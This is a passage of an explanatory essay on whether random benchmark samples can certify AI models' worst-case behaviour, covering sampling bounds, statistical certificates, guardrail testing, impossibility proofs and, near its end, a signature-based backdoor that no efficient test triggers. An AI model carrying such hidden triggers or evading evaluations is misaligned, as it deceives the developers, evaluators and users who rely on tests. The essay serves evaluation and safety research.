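# Can random benchmark instances certify the worst-case behaviour of AI models?

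## What "worst case" and "certify" mean for a tested model

A benchmark is a set of test questions or other tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers and outside evaluators run a model on the set and publish the share the model gets right. Readers usually take a score of 97% as a forecast for similar questions. It is harder to say whether the score is also evidence about the model's worst behaviour, on the rarest question or on one that a hostile person wrote, and discussing this requires some terms from statistics and computer science.

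### Instances, distributions and failure rates

An instance is one input to the model under test, such as a question, a logical formula or a chess position. A distribution gives each instance a probability. A fair die defines a distribution over six numbers, and the messages customers send to a company's chatbot define one that nobody can write down. A random benchmark is a test set whose instances are drawn at random from a stated distribution or generator, such as a program that prints random Sudoku grids.

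Many AI benchmarks are random only in a loose sense. People wrote or collected the questions, and evaluators treat them as a sample from a larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes two averages that a score can represent. "Benchmark accuracy" is average performance on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is average performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

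The failure rate, p, is the probability that a model fails on an instance drawn from a given distribution. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If f(x) is the probability that the model fails on instance x, and D(x) is the probability that the distribution yields x, then p is the sum of D(x) times f(x) over all instances. When the failure is a particular behaviour, such as giving out a password, f(x) is the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query makes the model produce that behaviour. Average-case performance is performance averaged over a distribution in this way. The tail is the part of the distribution where instances are rare and failure is most likely.

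Worst-case performance does not depend on D. It is the model's performance on the allowed instance it handles worst, so in terms of failure it is the largest value of f(x). The idea comes from the study of algorithms, where analysts summarize a program by its worst performance on any input of a given size (Roughgarden, 2020, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*). The sorting algorithm quicksort shows how much the two measures can differ. Its simplest version is fast on nearly every shuffled list but slow on a list that is already in order. Sorted lists are common in practice, but a shuffle of just 20 items comes out in order about once in 2.4 quintillion tries, so a test on shuffled lists would almost certainly miss the slow case.

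A model has no worst case until somebody specifies which inputs are allowed. For an image classifier, researchers often allow every picture within a small distance of a given photograph. For a public chatbot, the allowed set is more or less anything a person can type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts.

Adversarial evaluation, also called red-teaming, is testing in which a person or a program searches for instances that make the model fail. Evaluators tend to treat it as separate from benchmarking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to running automatically graded tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, puts red-teaming out of scope and describes it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". A red-teamer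 uses each answer to choose what to try next, which a benchmark does not do.

### Three questions behind one score

People often take a single benchmark score as the answer to three different questions:

1. The rate question: how often does the model fail on a random instance?
2. The exposure question: will the model fail at least once in n uses?
3. The any-input question: does any allowed input make the model fail?

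Suppose a model accepts 2^20 (1,048,576) different inputs and answers all of them correctly except one, on which it is always wrong. If every input is equally likely, its failure rate is 1 in 1,048,576, which is excellent by most standards.

An evaluator who does not know about the bad input tests the model on 10,000 random inputs. The chance that the bad input is among them is just under 1%. If a hundred evaluators each ran such a test, about 99 would report a perfect score. The other would report a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which is roughly a hundred times too high, but only that evaluator would know that a bad input exists.

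The answer to the exposure question depends on how much people use the model. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Random draws (n) | Chance of meeting the bad input at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.95% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% |
| 727,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% |
| 3,140,000 | 95% |

A million random uses will therefore probably include the bad input. A popular service can handle that many requests in a morning, so a fault that a test of 10,000 questions nearly always misses may well show up on the first day. In the last row, three million random draws still miss the bad input one time in twenty, because some draws repeat earlier ones. Checking every input once would find it for certain in 1,048,576 steps, but nobody can do that with 10^50 prompts.

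The answer to the any-input question is yes, and it was yes before anyone ran a test. An adversary who finds the bad input can send it every time, so the same model fails on 100% of that adversary's queries. The adversary has replaced the uniform distribution with one that puts all its weight on a single input.

Something close to this happened in 1994 with Intel's Pentium processor, which returned wrong answers when it divided certain pairs of numbers. Intel assumed that every pattern of 64 bits was equally likely and put the chance of an error at 1 in 9 billion divisions. Assuming 1,000 divisions a day, it concluded that a spreadsheet user would meet an error about once in 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) redid the estimate with numbers typical of financial spreadsheets. The risky divisors contain a long run of 1s in binary, which almost never occurs in random patterns but does occur in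 the results of ordinary calculations such as 4.1 − 1.1. IBM estimated roughly 1 error in 100 million divisions and 4.2 million divisions per user per day, or one error every 24 days.

Intel and IBM were both answering the exposure question about the same chip. IBM's failure rate was ninety times Intel's, and its number of uses, n, was 4,200 times Intel's, so most of the gap between 27,000 years and 24 days came from n. The rate could vary far more than that across applications. Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found rates from one in 40 billion on perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand in the most vulnerable applications. A failure rate depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs, so it is incomplete without the distribution. The any-input question could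 be answered without statistics, by a single division that anyone could type in. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's records that the chip gave 1.333739 for 4195835 divided by 3145727, instead of 1.33382045.

### Who needs the average and who needs the worst case

Someone who uses a spelling aid cares about its average performance. A wrong suggestion wastes a second or two, the next one is probably fine, and a word that the program always gets wrong is a nuisance at most. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this condition more generally, calling a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such situations, we care about average behaviour over periods long enough to collect new data and retrain the system. A burst of failures does little harm if somebody can correct the model before the losses add up.

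Insisting on the worst case can also lead to bad choices. Roughgarden's best-known example is the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. It takes exponentially long on some contrived problems, yet it routinely solves real problems with millions of variables. A user who chose by the worst case would pick the ellipsoid method, which has a far better worst-case guarantee but is too slow to compete in practice. The average is a safe guide when people know the inputs well, for instance from plenty of recent and representative data (Roughgarden 2020, *Distributional Analysis*). However, a guarantee based on the average may fail when the real inputs differ from the assumed ones.

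For a medical device, average performance is not enough, even though nobody is trying to break it. If the model with one bad input calculated drug doses and hospitals used it a million times a year, the failure rate would still be tiny, but at least one wrong dose during the year would be more likely than not, and it could be fatal. The failures would also fall unevenly across patients. If the bad input is one combination of weight, age and kidney function, a patient with that combination gets the wrong dose at every visit. The manufacturer needs to answer the exposure question for a very large n, but for that patient only the any-input question matters.

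When a system is under attack, only the any-input question matters. *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) contrasts two computers. "Murphy's computer" has to work despite random errors and mistakes. "Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham, has to work against an intelligent opponent who repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst moment. A failure rate measured on random inputs is useful for Murphy's computer, but for Satan's computer it gives only a rough estimate of how long an attacker guessing at random would need, and attackers seldom guess at random.

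One AI model can be in all of these positions at once. The same chatbot corrects a student's spelling, answers a nurse's question about a dose and receives messages from someone who wants it to leak private data. The choice between average and worst case should therefore depend on the use.

### Two strengths of "certify"

Certifying a model means establishing, under stated assumptions, a bound on its behaviour that holds either by proof or with a stated confidence. Researchers use "certify" for guarantees of very different strength.

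In the strong sense, a certificate covers every input in some set. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods for neural networks, defines this set for image classifiers and similar models as all inputs within a chosen distance of a given input. A verification program tries to prove that none of them changes the model's answer. If an input that changes the answer exists in that region, a deterministic verifier is guaranteed to withhold its certificate. A probabilistic verifier withholds it with at least a preset probability, say 99.9%, so the claim still covers every input in the region but has a small chance of being wrong. Exact verification is NP-complete, and in practice the known methods become too slow as networks grow. Faster methods use approximations, and these often fail to certify a model that is robust. Li and colleagues describe attacks as giving an upper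 bound on a model's robustness, because an attacker may miss an input that changes the answer, and proofs as giving a lower bound.

The weaker sense is the usual one for language models. In the procedure described in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator fixes a distribution of prompts and a property, for example that the model's response is safe. The evaluator then draws N prompts independently, counts the k good responses, and uses N and k to compute an interval for the true probability of a good response at a stated confidence, commonly 95%. A confidence of 95% means that if many evaluators followed this procedure, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability. The interval bounds the rate of good responses, so it allows bad ones if they are rare under the chosen distribution.

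Chaudhary and colleagues think this is the strongest guarantee available for real deployments. The space of prompts is too large to test in full, proof methods do not scale to such models, and the companies that own the leading ones do not give outsiders the internal parameters that proofs require. That leaves black-box tests, which use only a model's outputs. They also regard some local failures as inevitable in so large a space, which amounts to conceding before any testing that the model will fail on some inputs.

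The model with one bad input can earn the weak certificate but not the strong one. After 10,000 clean answers, an evaluator can certify with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, and the claim would be true. Checking all 1,048,576 inputs would reveal the bad one, so the evaluator would refuse the strong certificate. The size of a clean sample determines the lowest failure rate it can certify, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a boundary below which no benchmark of feasible size is enough.

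The definitions give one link between the two senses. Since p is the sum of D(x) times f(x) over all instances, each term is at most p, so f(x) is at most p divided by D(x). A bound on the rate therefore limits the failure probability on any instance that is common enough. For the model with one bad input, dividing 3 in 10,000 by 1 in 1,048,576 gives a bound of about 315, which is useless because a probability is never above 1. A useful bound for a rare instance requires either an enormous sample or some further fact about the model or the task.

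Suppose a model is tested on N instances drawn independently from a stated distribution and fails on k of them. Stated exactly, the title question is under what assumptions N and k establish, by proof or with stated confidence, an upper bound on the model's probability of failure that holds for every allowed instance. The evidence includes the statistics of sampling and proofs, some showing that no finite test can give such a bound and others that a random sample does for certain tasks. It also includes experiments on random logic puzzles, whose difficulty can jump at a threshold called a phase transition, and on language models given similar puzzles. Other experiments measure how much a determined search finds that sampling misses. The remaining evidence comes from attempts to forecast rare failures from small samples and from records of failures in real use.

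## What a clean random sample proves

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on n instances drawn independently from a distribution, and the model fails on none. Its failure rate on that distribution is probably low, but it may not be zero. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after this result.

### The rule of three

Let p be the model's unknown failure rate. The n instances are drawn independently, so the model handles all of them correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 10%, a run of 50 instances with no failures would happen only about once in 200 attempts, so an evaluator who sees such a run has good grounds to reject a failure rate of 10%.

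By convention, evaluators reject every rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and the highest plausible rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 clean tests, it gives 2.95%, compared with 3% from the rule.

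The calculation assumes nothing about the model, and its result does not depend on the number of possible inputs. A clean run of 520 prompts puts the limit on the failure rate at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, whether the distribution covers a thousand questions or 10^50. The calculation does require that the draws are independent, that they come from the distribution the evaluator cares about, and that the grader recognises a failure when one occurs.

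The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated use, not the probability that this particular model's true rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. Raising the confidence to 99% only increases the 3 to 4.6, and 99.9% increases it to 6.9, but cutting the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

When the model fails on some instances, evaluators use the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its upper limit after k failures is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. With k = 0, that chance is (1 − p)^n, so the rule of three is a special case. For 520 prompts, one failure raises the limit from 0.57% to about 0.91%. Many papers report a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the upper and lower ends. This raises the zero-failure limit to about 3.7/n, so published limits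 for the same clean result can differ by almost a quarter.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) tested the interval on a real language model by sending it one fixed prompt many times and counting harmful answers. At a temperature of 0.7 (the temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words) they saw none, so the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. At a temperature of 1.0 they saw four, and the interval jumped when a harmful answer turned up. The lower end is usually zero for a well-behaved model, because a sample without failures can't show that failures happen.

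### How far a clean result should move a belief

A regulator may care less about the limit than about how much a clean test should change their mind. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculated this by comparing the hypothesis that a model has some elevated failure rate with the hypothesis that it has half that rate. Kaur says a halving is the improvement that safety reports claim most often.

The comparison uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a clean run, with elevated rate p and acceptable rate p/2, it is

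[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds of "elevated" by this ratio to get the odds after the test. A ratio near 1 means the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the test, and a ratio near 0 means the test has almost ruled out the elevated rate.

For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the elevated rate a probability of about 7%. For an elevated rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should lower the probability only from 50% to about 44%. The clean result is weak evidence against this lower rate because a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would often get through 520 without failing.

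The number of clean prompts, n, needed to reach a target ratio is roughly −ln(target) divided by p/2. The target should depend on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator needs a ratio of 1/100, which takes 915 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

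The number of prompts needed, n, rises as the failure rate p falls, so any cap on prompts sets a lowest rate that testing can address. Kaur sets the cap at 100,000 independent prompts. The lowest rate is then about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000, for the weak target of halving the odds, and about 1 in 11,000 for the regulator's stricter target. If the rate is lower than that, a clean result within the cap can't meet the target, however varied the prompts are.

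This impossibility result depends on the cap, and automated testing keeps getting cheaper. A developer who could afford ten million independent prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold. The 1/n relationship is harder to avoid. Kaur writes that "The mathematics is elementary" and traces it to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand on trials in which no patient suffers the feared side effect. The contribution Kaur claims is to test design, in showing that a laboratory can work out before running a test what a clean result would entitle it to say.

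The scoring rule also matters because it defines what counts as a failure. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers raises the measured failure rate, which can lift a category of harm back above the boundary, but the laboratory is then certifying a broader kind of failure than before.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is 0.133%. A single failure is stronger evidence when the elevated rate is lower than that, and a clean result is stronger when it is higher. At an elevated rate of 1%, a single failure in 520 prompts even counts in the model's favour, since we would expect about five failures at that rate and between two and three at the acceptable one.

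A clean random sample is evidence about how often a model fails, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can produce a harmful output at all, under any method of asking. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1 whatever the sample size, because a model with one rare weakness would usually pass too. A failure that the evaluator can reproduce is much stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio is one divided by the chance of a false alarm, so if that chance is 1%, the failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce a harmful output by 100.

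### Eight test suites against the boundary

Kaur then checked eight widely used evaluation suites without running any models. For each suite, Kaur took the number of prompts, assumed various true failure rates, and calculated the chance that a model with each rate would complete the test without a failure. The table gives these chances.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
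|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The eight suites range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a much-cited set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails on 1% of such requests will almost never pass all 520, but one that fails on 0.1% will do so 59.4% of the time. To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If the rate is 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995, which is more than any of the suites has.

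Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more data than bounding one model's rate. Suppose one model fails on 1% of prompts and an improved version fails on 0.5%. A test on AdvBench would detect the improvement 22.6% of the time, and a test on the 2,100-prompt suite would detect it 59.3% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer could have good evidence that its new model fails on less than 1% of prompts and still not know whether it is safer than the old one.

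Kaur acknowledges some weak points in the audit. Published estimates of failure rates for leading models are scarce, so the assumed rates are educated guesses. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, which has 250 prompts, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, while the largest suite is a multiple-choice quiz about safety. Putting them on one scale makes sense only because people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about deployment. None of this affects the table, which follows from (1 − p)^n.

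### When the prompts are related

Benchmark authors often write a few dozen templates and then paraphrase or fill in each one many times. If a model fails on one prompt from a template, it is more likely to fail on the others, so each additional prompt from that template adds less information than an independently drawn one would.

In the extreme case, all the prompts in a family succeed or fail together, so 520 prompts in families of 25 amount to only about 21 independent tests. A model with a 1% failure rate would then pass all 520 about 81% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent.

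Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it has removed 70% of the sample.

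Putting 153 into the rule of three raises the limit from 0.57% to about 2%. That figure is rough, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average and does not give the exact chance of seeing no failures. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. Here that model gives a limit of about 1.2%. The limits from both methods are at least twice what an evaluator would report by treating all 520 prompts as independent.

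Sending the same prompt several times creates the same problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test that drew three answers to each prompt from several models. No failures occurred in 81.7% of prompt–model pairs, but several prompts failed all three times, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures.

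The best way to divide a fixed number of test answers among prompts therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the failure rate p across a distribution, the best use of 520 answers is one answer to each of 520 independently drawn prompts. Each answer is an independent draw that fails with probability exactly p, so the rule of three applies. For the elicitation probability f(x) of a particular prompt, a single answer is poor evidence. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one answer from the model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers to the same prompt only 92.5% of the time, and three answers matched it 95% of the time.

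Published reports often leave the unit of testing unclear. Kaur's example is the model card (a developer's public description of a model) for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic drew five answers to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. Counting by prompt gives 4 failures in 328, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the card does not give the number of bad answers among the 1,640. It describes clustering only in words, noting that one flagged prompt produced bad answers in about half of its samples. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from leading developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None gave the information about dependence between answers needed to interpret such a count.

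### When users send something else

The other condition is that the test instances come from the distribution that matters. Intel's arithmetic in its estimate for the Pentium was correct, but the estimate did not meet this condition because spreadsheets do not produce uniformly random numbers.

Kaur shows how bad the mismatch can be between the test distribution Q and the distribution of real use P. Suppose the model fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else. If A is very rare under Q but contains nearly all real use, the test will almost certainly come out clean, yet the model will fail nearly all the time in use. A clean sample from Q therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P unless the evaluator adds an assumption that connects the two distributions.

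One sufficient assumption is that no input is more than C times as common in real use as in the test. Then the failure rate in real use is at most C times the failure rate under test, because each term in the sum grows by at most that factor. With C = 10, the limit of 0.57% from 520 clean prompts becomes 5.7%. With C = 200, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. In the extreme case, an attacker always sends the same input x, so C is 1/D(x) and the result is the bound on f(x) from the previous section. Evaluators seldom have grounds for any particular value of C, because they know too little about the distribution of real use.

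To see how large the gap might be in practice, Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure used shared words, and the other used a neural network that represents sentences as lists of numbers. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the user queries.

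This shows that the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary traffic, as expected, since benchmark prompts are meant to be harmful and most people ask about homework and emails. The users who matter most for safety are the few who send malicious requests, and Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. Similar wording does not guarantee a similar failure rate either. The comparison gives reason to doubt that P and Q match, but it does not measure how far apart the failure rates are.

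### What a statistical certificate covers

Several research groups now issue statistical certificates for language models, using the procedure that Chaudhary and colleagues set out. The certificates differ in what they cover, and they often cover less than a reader might guess from the papers' titles.

The narrowest guarantee covers a single prompt. Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on f(x), the probability that a fixed prompt x yields a harmful answer, over all the random choices the model might make while writing. Their method treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a word fragment, and it adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds. Given the grader's verdicts, this total is certain not to exceed f(x), but it may be too low, so it cannot show that a prompt is safe.

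A certificate can also cover whole conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) starts from 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. For each goal, the researchers had language models write 100 milder questions on related topics, then linked questions with similar meanings. A random walk along the links produces a conversation, and another language model judges whether any answer in it is catastrophic. The researchers drew 50 conversations for each goal and sampling method, and computed 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability that a conversation contains a catastrophic answer.

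When the conversations included jailbreak text (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), the median interval for DeepSeek-R1's catastrophe rate on cybercrime was 72% to 94%. For Amazon's Nova Premier it was 0 to 7.1%, which is what zero failures in 50 gives. A gift from Amazon Research supported the work. Nova Premier did well on conversations assembled from these questions in these ways and scored by this judge, but a catastrophe rate of 1 in 14 would still be consistent with the data.

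*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of coverage. For each prompt, the program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer and tracks the total probability of acceptable, unacceptable and unresolved answers. These totals give guaranteed upper and lower limits on how often the model behaves acceptably on that prompt. A prompt counts as risky if the model misbehaves on it more than 10% of the time. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of requests wrapped in adversarial instructions, and applied the Clopper-Pearson formula to the number of risky ones.

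With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy test were risky for each of five open models. A prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of responding with an email address from a leaked corporate archive. The certificate holds only for those exact model weights at temperature 1, and for answers of up to 16 word fragments in the privacy test and 32 in the others. Prompts that the program could not resolve count as not risky, so the certificate can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

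Chaudhary and colleagues used an earlier version of the same program on one of those five models, Qwen3-4B, and certified at least a 24% chance that it would reveal private email information. The 24% and 42% figures don't contradict each other, because each applies to its own distribution of prompts and definition of failure.

Certificates for guardrails are closer to what a company would want to buy. A guardrail is a filter that blocks malicious requests before they reach a model. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026), the filter is itself a language model with written instructions. The aim is to choose instructions that make it miss at most, say, 10% of attacks.

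An evaluator who tests 20 sets of instructions on the same sample and keeps the best has had 20 chances of a lucky result, a problem that ordinary benchmark users often ignore. Jawad and colleagues correct for it in two ways, one of which splits the permitted 10% chance of error equally among the 20 candidates. Each must then pass at the 0.5% level, which raises the limit for a clean run of m attacks from 2.3/m to 5.3/m. A developer who keeps adjusting a model and retesting it also gets repeated chances of a lucky result. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways in which benchmarks can mislead people who make decisions with them, including that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like.

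On fresh test data, every set of instructions that Jawad and colleagues certified kept its miss rate at or below the target. They state that the guarantee no longer holds if the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model changes, and that it does not cover an attacker who adapts. They also tested an attacker who may send up to 100 variations of each request. Instructions certified at 10% missed at most 7% of attacks, while uncertified instructions from a standard optimiser missed 80% after 40 tries. They rightly call this test a diagnostic, because the certificate does not cover repeated attempts.

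*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies models that grade other models' answers, gives perhaps the clearest statement of scope. Its certificate applies to one combination of answering model, sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of user prompts. Changing the answering model, the settings or the prompt distribution requires a new certificate, although a finished grader needs only one pass over newly labelled data to get one. If a developer updated a chatbot every few weeks, the certificates would need renewing just as often.

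These certificates put a lower limit on the worst case but no upper limit. The failure rate p is an average of f(x), and the largest value of f(x) is at least as high as the average, so a lower limit on p is also a lower limit on the worst case. In half of the cybercrime scenarios, the interval for DeepSeek-R1 started at 72% or higher. For each of those scenarios, we can be 95% confident that some conversation gets a catastrophic answer at least 72% of the time.

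An upper limit on the failure rate does not limit the worst case, as the example of the model with one bad input showed. If a scenario had a million equally likely conversations, the 7.1% limit for Nova Premier would allow it to fail every time on 71,000 of them.

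## Proofs that a finite sample cannot settle the worst case

A random sample with no failures puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate, and the bound gets lower as the sample grows. But if an evaluator knows only a model's answers, no finite sample bounds the model's worst case, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Two models with the same test results

Suppose an evaluator sends a model a finite list of inputs and every answer is acceptable. Another possible model gives the same answers on that list but a harmful answer to some input outside it. The evaluator's records for the two models would be identical, so any procedure that relies only on the records must reach the same verdict on both. If it certifies that the first model never fails, it also wrongly certifies the second. An evaluator who must never issue a false certificate therefore can't certify either model.

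Choosing each input based on earlier answers, as red-teamers do, doesn't help. The two models give the same answer at every step, so the tester ends up sending both of them the same inputs.

If a bad input is fixed before the tester chooses any questions, the tester might find it by luck. Suppose a model fails on exactly one of N inputs, and each is equally likely to be the bad one. The first query finds it with probability 1/N. After a miss, the remaining inputs are still equally likely. After q different queries, the chance of having found it is q/N, however the tester chose them.

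| Possible inputs (N) | Chance that a billion different queries find the one bad input |
|---|---|
| 2^30 (1.07 billion) | 93% |
| 2^40 (1.1 trillion) | 0.09% |
| 10^50 (ten-token prompts) | 1 in 10^41 |

Trying every ten-token prompt at a billion queries a second would take 10^41 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

If a billion random queries turn up no bad inputs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3,300 of the 1.1 trillion inputs are bad. To rule out even a single bad input with the same confidence, the tester would have to try 95% of all the inputs.

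Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends the calculation from one bad input to a scattered set of them. A hash function (a rule that turns each input into a random-looking number) marks a fraction ε of all inputs as triggers, on which the model misbehaves. Each query has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, so m queries hit one with probability at most mε, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier results. But under this construction, ordinary users encounter triggers just as rarely as testers do. Srivastava points out that a failure can be common in use and still escape a tester who can choose any input only if somebody on the deployment side knows something the tester does not.

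These proofs concern what is possible, but real models' errors are rarely scattered at random. The Pentium's risky divisors shared a pattern of binary digits, and a tester who had noticed it could have found wrong answers far faster than q/N implies. Ordinary training may also never produce the second model in the argument. An evaluator can reasonably appeal to either point, but the certificate would then depend on an assumption about errors or training, not on the sample alone.

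### When the developer has seen the test

The rule of three also assumes that the test instances are new to the model. Developers now train large models on much of the public internet, which includes many test sets. A similar argument shows that the evaluator may then be unable to estimate even the model's average performance.

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) describes a game between a learner, Lauren, and an evaluator, Evelyn. Both receive the same n labelled examples, drawn at random from a distribution D. Lauren builds a model from these examples and anything else she likes. Evelyn sees the model's answers on the shared examples and must estimate its average score over D. Evaluation is possible if her error shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever model Lauren builds.

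Whether it does depends on how concentrated D is. Talwar calls a distribution amenable if a small number of instances has most of the probability. More exactly, D is amenable for a sequence a_1, a_2, ... if the a_t come arbitrarily close to zero and, for every t, there is a set of at most t instances that a random draw falls outside with probability at most a_t. In Talwar's example, a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, the 1,000 most common words make up nearly three quarters of the text and the 100,000 most common nearly 99%, so a_1,000 is a little over 0.25 and a_100,000 a little over 0.01.

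For a distribution like this, shared examples are good enough. A large sample contains nearly all the instances that matter, and Evelyn has seen the model's answers to them. It makes no difference that Lauren trained on them. If passengers keep asking a transit agency's chatbot "How much is a monthly pass?", a model that has memorised the right answer will also give it to them.

Talwar's Theorem 9 establishes the converse, that evaluation in this game requires an amenable distribution. The proof uses a pair of predictors:

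1. Draw k shared examples and let U be the set of different instances among them.
2. Build two predictors that give the same answers on U. Outside U, the good one answers well and the bad one answers badly.
3. Evelyn sees only the answers on U, so she gives both predictors the same estimate.
4. Let τ be the difference in score between a good and a bad answer. The true averages then differ by at least τ times the probability of drawing an instance outside U.
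5. If Evelyn's error is at most e(k) for each predictor, the true averages are at most 2e(k) apart. The probability of falling outside U is therefore at most 2e(k)/τ.

U has at most k instances, so the last step is the definition of amenability with a_k = 2e(k)/τ. If Evelyn's error goes to zero, so does a_k.

Suppose a public benchmark contains 1,000 of a million equally likely questions. One model can answer all million, and another has memorised the 1,000 and gets everything else wrong. Both score 100% on the benchmark, but their true accuracies are 100% and 0.1%. Any single accuracy figure Evelyn reports will be wrong by at least 49.95 percentage points for one of them. The distribution is amenable because the set of questions is finite, but a_t falls so slowly that Evelyn would need to sample most of the questions.

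This result is about the average score, and its proof assumes a developer, or learner, that Talwar acknowledges is very adversarial. Talwar asks whether some reasonable, checkable restriction on learners would avoid the result. Real developers have probably distorted scores less than the theorem allows. Talwar cites work on image classifiers in which scores dropped noticeably on fresh test sets but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. That is reassuring for choosing between models, but less so for estimating the actual failure rate.

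Fresh labelled examples, drawn after the model is fixed, can be used to estimate average accuracy for any model and any distribution. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 of them determine a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. (Talwar also shows that for some kinds of task, fresh unlabelled examples can replace many of the labelled ones.) A sample of 18,400 does not certify the worst case, because it would nearly always miss a single bad question among the million.

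### Backdoors that no efficient test can trigger

So far the second model has been hypothetical, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could build one. In its example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-back data and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision. Snoogle then sells a service that tells applicants how to alter the last few digits of the amount they request to get approved.

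The backdoor uses a digital signature, a standard cryptographic tool for proving who wrote a message. It works as follows:

1. Snoogle generates two keys. The secret key produces signatures and the public key checks them.
2. The model treats one part of every input as a message and another part, such as those last few digits, as a possible signature of it.
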